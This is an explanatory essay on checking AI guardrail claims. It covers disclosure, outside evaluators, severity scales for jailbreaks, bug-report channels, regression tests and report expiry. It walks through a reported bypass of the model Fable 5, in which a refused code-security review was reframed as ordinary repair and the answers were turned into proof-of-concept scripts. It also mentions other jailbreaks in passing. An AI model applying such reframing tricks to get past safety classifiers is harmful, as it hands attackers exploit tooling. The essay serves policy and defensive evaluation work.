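A system card can include a conclusion about a model's danger that the guardrail tests don't address. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes how the earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 placed the model above Anthropic's threshold for helping with known chemical and biological weapons but below the one for novel weapons. Anthropic still introduced protective measures for both kinds. The thresholds explain why the company wanted guardrails, but they aren't evidence that the guardrails work.

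### What to withhold and how outsiders can check it

Some details would help attackers, such as a working jailbreak or a set of expert questions that lays out the stages of making a weapon. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, because they may end up in a later model's training data. In a piece summarised by UK AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for being as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets and insights about jailbreaks.

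By that standard, most of the specimen is safe to publish. An attacker gains very little from knowing that 60 people tried for 40 hours each, and nothing from the false positive rate. Success rates for each family of attack are riskier to publish because they show where the guardrail is weakest. The developer could publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to an outside evaluator. Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, but those hardly apply to the counts behind a rate.

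The report should mark what has been left out. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under the EU Code, developers give the AI Office the full Model Report and publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

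For details that are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The statement should explain what the third party did, because "We reviewed the results" could mean that someone read a summary. A statement such as "We chose 300 transcripts at random, graded them without seeing the developer's scores, and found no missed failures" lets readers conclude, with 95% confidence, that the developer's grader missed failures in fewer than 1% of the transcripts. In a test with 100,000 transcripts, that could still be almost 1,000 missed failures, so the evaluator should also read the answers most likely to be harmful.

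Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes three purposes for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, follows AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other evaluators. SecureBio tests models with safeguards on, in a form as close as possible to what the developer will release, and also asks for a version without safety filters. Comparing the two shows how much the safeguards contribute. SecureBio publishes some of its reports independently of the developers, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

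Access rules determine whether such checks are possible after release. The EU Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an accepted one. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publishing a finding by more than 30 business days. These terms would remove much of the pressure to stay silent that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, at least for evaluators a developer accepts.

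A reader without special access can recalculate the upper limit from the reported counts and check that the version and date in the report match the product on sale. Customers can also send their own sample of legitimate requests through the configuration they use and compare the block rate with the published one. If the specimen's developer reports 1.4% and the system blocks 60 of a customer's 1,000 ordinary debugging requests, either the customer's work differs from the developer's sample or the guardrail has changed since the test.

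## After release: new bypasses, severity ratings and retesting

After release, someone may find a bypass that the testers missed. The developer must then judge how serious it is, decide whether to repair the guardrail, and work out which claims in the verification report still hold. Anthropic had to start doing this within days of launching Claude Fable 5.

### The suspension of Fable 5

When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had never claimed the safeguards were perfect. It expected narrow bypasses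 and thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Sally Vincent, a threat researcher at the security company Exabeam, similarly warned in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* that claims of jailbreak resistance describe a single moment.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a bypass within days. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request. She explains in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that they used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. In several manual steps, they turned its answers into scripts that test the repairs. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown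 rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon worried most about "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams use these to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can build on them.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. At 5:21 pm the company received an order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so by about 10 pm it had taken both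 models offline for everyone.

Accounts of that day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said that the government demanded the models' removal without explaining the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. According to IAPP, a senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging them".

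Talks in Washington ended without agreement on 16 June. Ten days later the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. iTnews reports that the Commerce Secretary's letter reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

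### Two readings of the bypass

Anthropic judged the bypass by the output it produced. The company argued that the bypass gave attackers no advantage because weaker models could find the same flaws, and that withdrawing models over findings like this would stop every developer from releasing new ones.

The government was more concerned about the model behind the guardrail, which was the same one used in Mythos 5. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached that level. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). On this view, weaker models' success with the same flaws proved little, because the bypass might also work for tasks those models couldn't do.

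Amazon's findings, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe them, can't settle the disagreement. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, a bypass that unlocks all of Mythos's abilities looks the same as one that unlocks only routine debugging. To tell them apart, testers would need to try the technique on code containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found those flaws too, the government's reading would be the better one. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

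Moussouris sided with Anthropic, arguing that the model did what defenders need and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic chose her to read the paper, but it would be hard to dismiss her as the company's ally because she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and later criticised Anthropic's repair.

The order is also weak evidence that the bypass was dangerous, because officials may have had other reasons for issuing it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was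 released.

### What the 99% figure confirms

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials. A 99.5% block rate, for example, could mean 1 miss in 200 attempts, which would put the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 2.3%, or 100 misses in 20,000, which would put it at about 0.6%.

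It is also unclear what counted as a case. Engineers could have repeated Amazon's prompts or tried the same idea with new code and wording. The second test would be much better evidence that they had blocked the technique and not just particular examples of it. With a miss rate of 1%, a user who made 69 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, though Anthropic might notice someone who kept trying.

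A bigger problem is that someone who uses Amazon's technique might get much the same help even after a block. Anthropic sends the blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that matched Fable 5's results in the company's comparison. The 99% measures only how often Fable 5 doesn't answer, so it may include cases where the user still gets the vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that the help was harmless, this doesn't matter, but then the new block adds little protection. If the government was right, what matters is whether any version of the technique still gives access to abilities that Opus lacks.

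Anthropic also writes that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers said this of both the old and the new safeguards, so their assessment doesn't show that the repair improved anything.

Anthropic didn't say how much the repair increased false positives, though MeriTalk reported that the company would refine the classifier over the following weeks. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do the affected coding and debugging every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos instead. A full account of the repair would give the false positive rates before and after, alongside the 99% figure.

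### Anthropic's severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which it works.
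- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The rater adds the scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rater may raise the level but not lower it. For example, the rater may raise it if the flaw will take a long time to repair, or if a single output is so dangerous that it warrants a response by itself.

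If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with hypothetical examples involving Log4Shell. In two of them, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. In a third, someone does the same with a present-day model. The model behaves the same way, but the gain is now zero, so the rating drops to CJS-0.

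Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0 if the technique can do no more than Anthropic says. Using the scale would have focused both sides on a question they could test, what the technique adds to widely available tools, though it wouldn't have ended the argument. To address the government's concern fairly, a rater would have to score the most the technique can achieve, which one demonstration on easy code may not show.

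Measuring only what a jailbreak adds beyond other available tools can hide the total risk, as it can in the uplift calculation. When one company releases a capable model with poor guardrails, jailbreaks of every other company's models get lower ratings.

Some scores can also change overnight, because a technique gets zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score once it is public. Each rating therefore needs a date, and the flaw should be rated again when the technique is published. A developer can also get a lower rating for the same flaw by persuading a researcher to stay silent.

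### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework aims to provide a common way to measure the seriousness of bypasses of a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The first two components in the table below make up severity, and the other two make up likelihood. The component descriptions come from Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

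| Component | Matching axis in Anthropic's draft | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools or models | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
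| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The combined rating runs from low to critical. As in Anthropic's draft, the baseline moves as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. A score of zero means that the developer should deal with the flaw through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful.

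The two scales differ most in how they treat capability gain. Anthropic's draft stops scoring if capability gain is zero and otherwise adds the four scores together, so a jailbreak that helps only slightly could still get a high total by being broad, easy and public. In the Forum's framework, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling, which should prevent this. Anthropic reserves its top capability score, 4, for jailbreaks that give expert-level output or greatly speed up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused, while the Forum gives its top score, 3, when the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. A complete bypass of the safeguards on a model only slightly better than free tools might therefore get the Forum's top score while giving experts little help.

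Tom's Hardware found the documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the second one. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. A report written this month could include a provisional rating, with the version number, but a release shouldn't depend on it.

Neither scale accounts for how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring system from an AI bug-bounty programme, gives this 40% of the total. In its worked example, a technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models scores 6.95 out of 10, with 2.55 of those points coming from its reach. Even if reach doesn't change how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, it shows how many developers need a warning.

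### Who rates the failure

Anthropic wrote the July draft and decided that the most prominent bypass of its own model was minor. It made a similar judgement about another researcher's separate claim. Kovacs, writing for the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic concluded some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information from public sources. Both judgements may be correct, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for much of the evidence.

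Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished rules, so one company's most serious category might include jailbreaks that another considers minor. They welcome Anthropic's draft and want other companies to join the work. However, a published scale solves only part of the problem, because a developer with a reason to play down bypasses can still choose the scores.

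The proposed remedy is an appeal to an independent expert, who would apply the published rules. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics, which would make it easy to spot a developer that did this regularly. A verification report can do something similar on a small scale by giving each known bypass two severity ratings, the developer's and an outsider's, and explaining any difference.

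### Getting bypasses reported

A developer can't rate or repair a bypass that nobody reports. In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Developers may fail to respond partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence.

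Anthropic has two channels for reporting jailbreaks, with very different rules. Researchers need Anthropic's approval to join the programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even flaws Anthropic has already fixed. For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme after the suspension that anyone can use without such an agreement. Researchers in this second programme may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other affected companies, but they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does.

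They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and set a date for publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done something like this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, although taking part is voluntary for developers.

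These arrangements affect how reassuring a lack of serious bypass reports after release should be. Three months without one is fairly good news if the developer has an open reporting channel, answers reports and lets people publish. Without a channel, people may just have sold their jailbreaks, posted them where the developer didn't look, or given up. A verification report should therefore state how outsiders can report a bypass, what they may publish and how many reports the developer has received.

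### When a report goes out of date

Some changes make old results doubtful on the day they happen. The table suggests a minimum response to each.

| Event | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or classifier version | It may refuse different requests, and a new model may have new abilities | Everything, including new attack campaigns |
| Changed standing instructions (the system prompt) | These can alter how often the model refuses | Fixed attacks and ordinary requests, then campaigns if the results move |
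| New tool | An answer can now become an action | Attacks that use the tool, and each forbidden action |
| New language or file type | The classifier may have seen few examples of it | Harmful and harmless requests in the new form |
| New public technique | Attackers no longer have to discover it | The technique, reworded versions, and campaigns by people who know it |
| False assumption | The tests covered a different group of attackers | Whichever control depended on the assumption |

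In April 2026, unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, a restricted model, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. Any test result that assumed only vetted users could reach the model no longer matched its actual conditions of use.

New public techniques are harder to keep track of because they appear outside the company. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter has warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A developer that had tested only conversational attacks would have good reason to test again after reading this. Developers need to assign someone on staff to watch for such news.

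#### Regression tests

A regression test reruns every known bypass after each update to check that the change hasn't brought back an old fault. The test set should include reworded versions of each bypass and harmless requests that resemble it, since a repair can still block the bypass while the false positive rate steadily rises.

MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, wants attacks stored as code that others can check and rerun. It also plans to revise its list of attack types as new ones appear while keeping results comparable over time. A developer can do both by keeping a fixed set of attacks and a growing one. If it instead adds ten new attacks to a single set and the block rate falls from 99% to 95%, readers can't tell whether the guardrail got worse or the test got harder.

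Regression tests need few resources and are worth running daily, but a pass is only weak evidence that a classifier will block the next bypass. Suppose a developer has trained its classifier to block a known jailbreak. A generally strong classifier might then pass the regression test 99.5% of the time, and a weak one 98%. By Kaur's method, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.98/0.995, about 0.985. If the classifier was equally likely to be weak or strong before the test, a pass lowers the probability that it is weak from 50% to 49.6%.

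If the testers use a family of attacks that the developer has never trained against, a strong classifier might block an attack 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. One pass would then lower the probability that the classifier is weak from 50% to 25%, and passes on five unrelated families would lower it to 0.4%. These percentages are invented, but passing a new attack is stronger evidence than passing one the developer has already repaired, because a repair aimed at one attack makes strong and weak guardrails perform alike on that attack.

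FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, built from 67 known techniques, found none, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone has found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. The search's result may still be accurate for the techniques it used. Whatever Vassilev's proof establishes, developers should plan for attacks that no one has identified yet.

#### Setting an expiry date

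A report also needs an expiry date, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same. One way to set the date is from how often serious bypasses of similar guardrails appear. If they appear at random, once every six months on average, the chance of none in *t* months is *e*^(−*t*/6), which is 85% after one month, 61% after three and 37% after six. A developer who wants at least an 80% chance that the report still holds on its last day would set it to expire after about 40 days.

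The average rate of serious bypasses is hard to know for a new guardrail. If nobody has reported one in the first three months, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of three bypasses per three months, or one a month. The true rate is probably lower, but three months without a report isn't enough to confirm that. The calculation also assumes that people are looking for bypasses and reporting what they find, and that attackers aren't getting better. Easier access to a more capable attacking model would be a reason to retest sooner.

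For the fictional Assistant 3.2, the statement of validity might read:

> This report covers Assistant 3.2 with classifier version 14, as offered to general users through the API and tested from 2 to 27 November 2026. It expires on 6 January 2027, or sooner if we change the model, classifier, standing instructions or tools, or if our outside laboratory confirms a new way to obtain working ransomware. Only new attack campaigns can extend it; passing regression tests is not enough. We will announce an early expiry on this page within one working day. Anyone may report a bypass through the form below and publish the finding 30 days later.

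The outside laboratory decides whether a bypass is real, so the developer can't keep its own report valid by dismissing a reported bypass. The statement also makes no exception for bypasses with a low severity rating. The requirement concerns whether attackers obtain working ransomware, regardless of whether another company's model would have written the same code.

A guardrail may still work after its report expires. A customer might reasonably keep using the assistant for a few weeks while the developer runs new test campaigns, especially if the product hasn't changed and no one has reported a bypass. But the developer shouldn't use the old figures to justify releasing a new version or offering the assistant to a riskier group of users.
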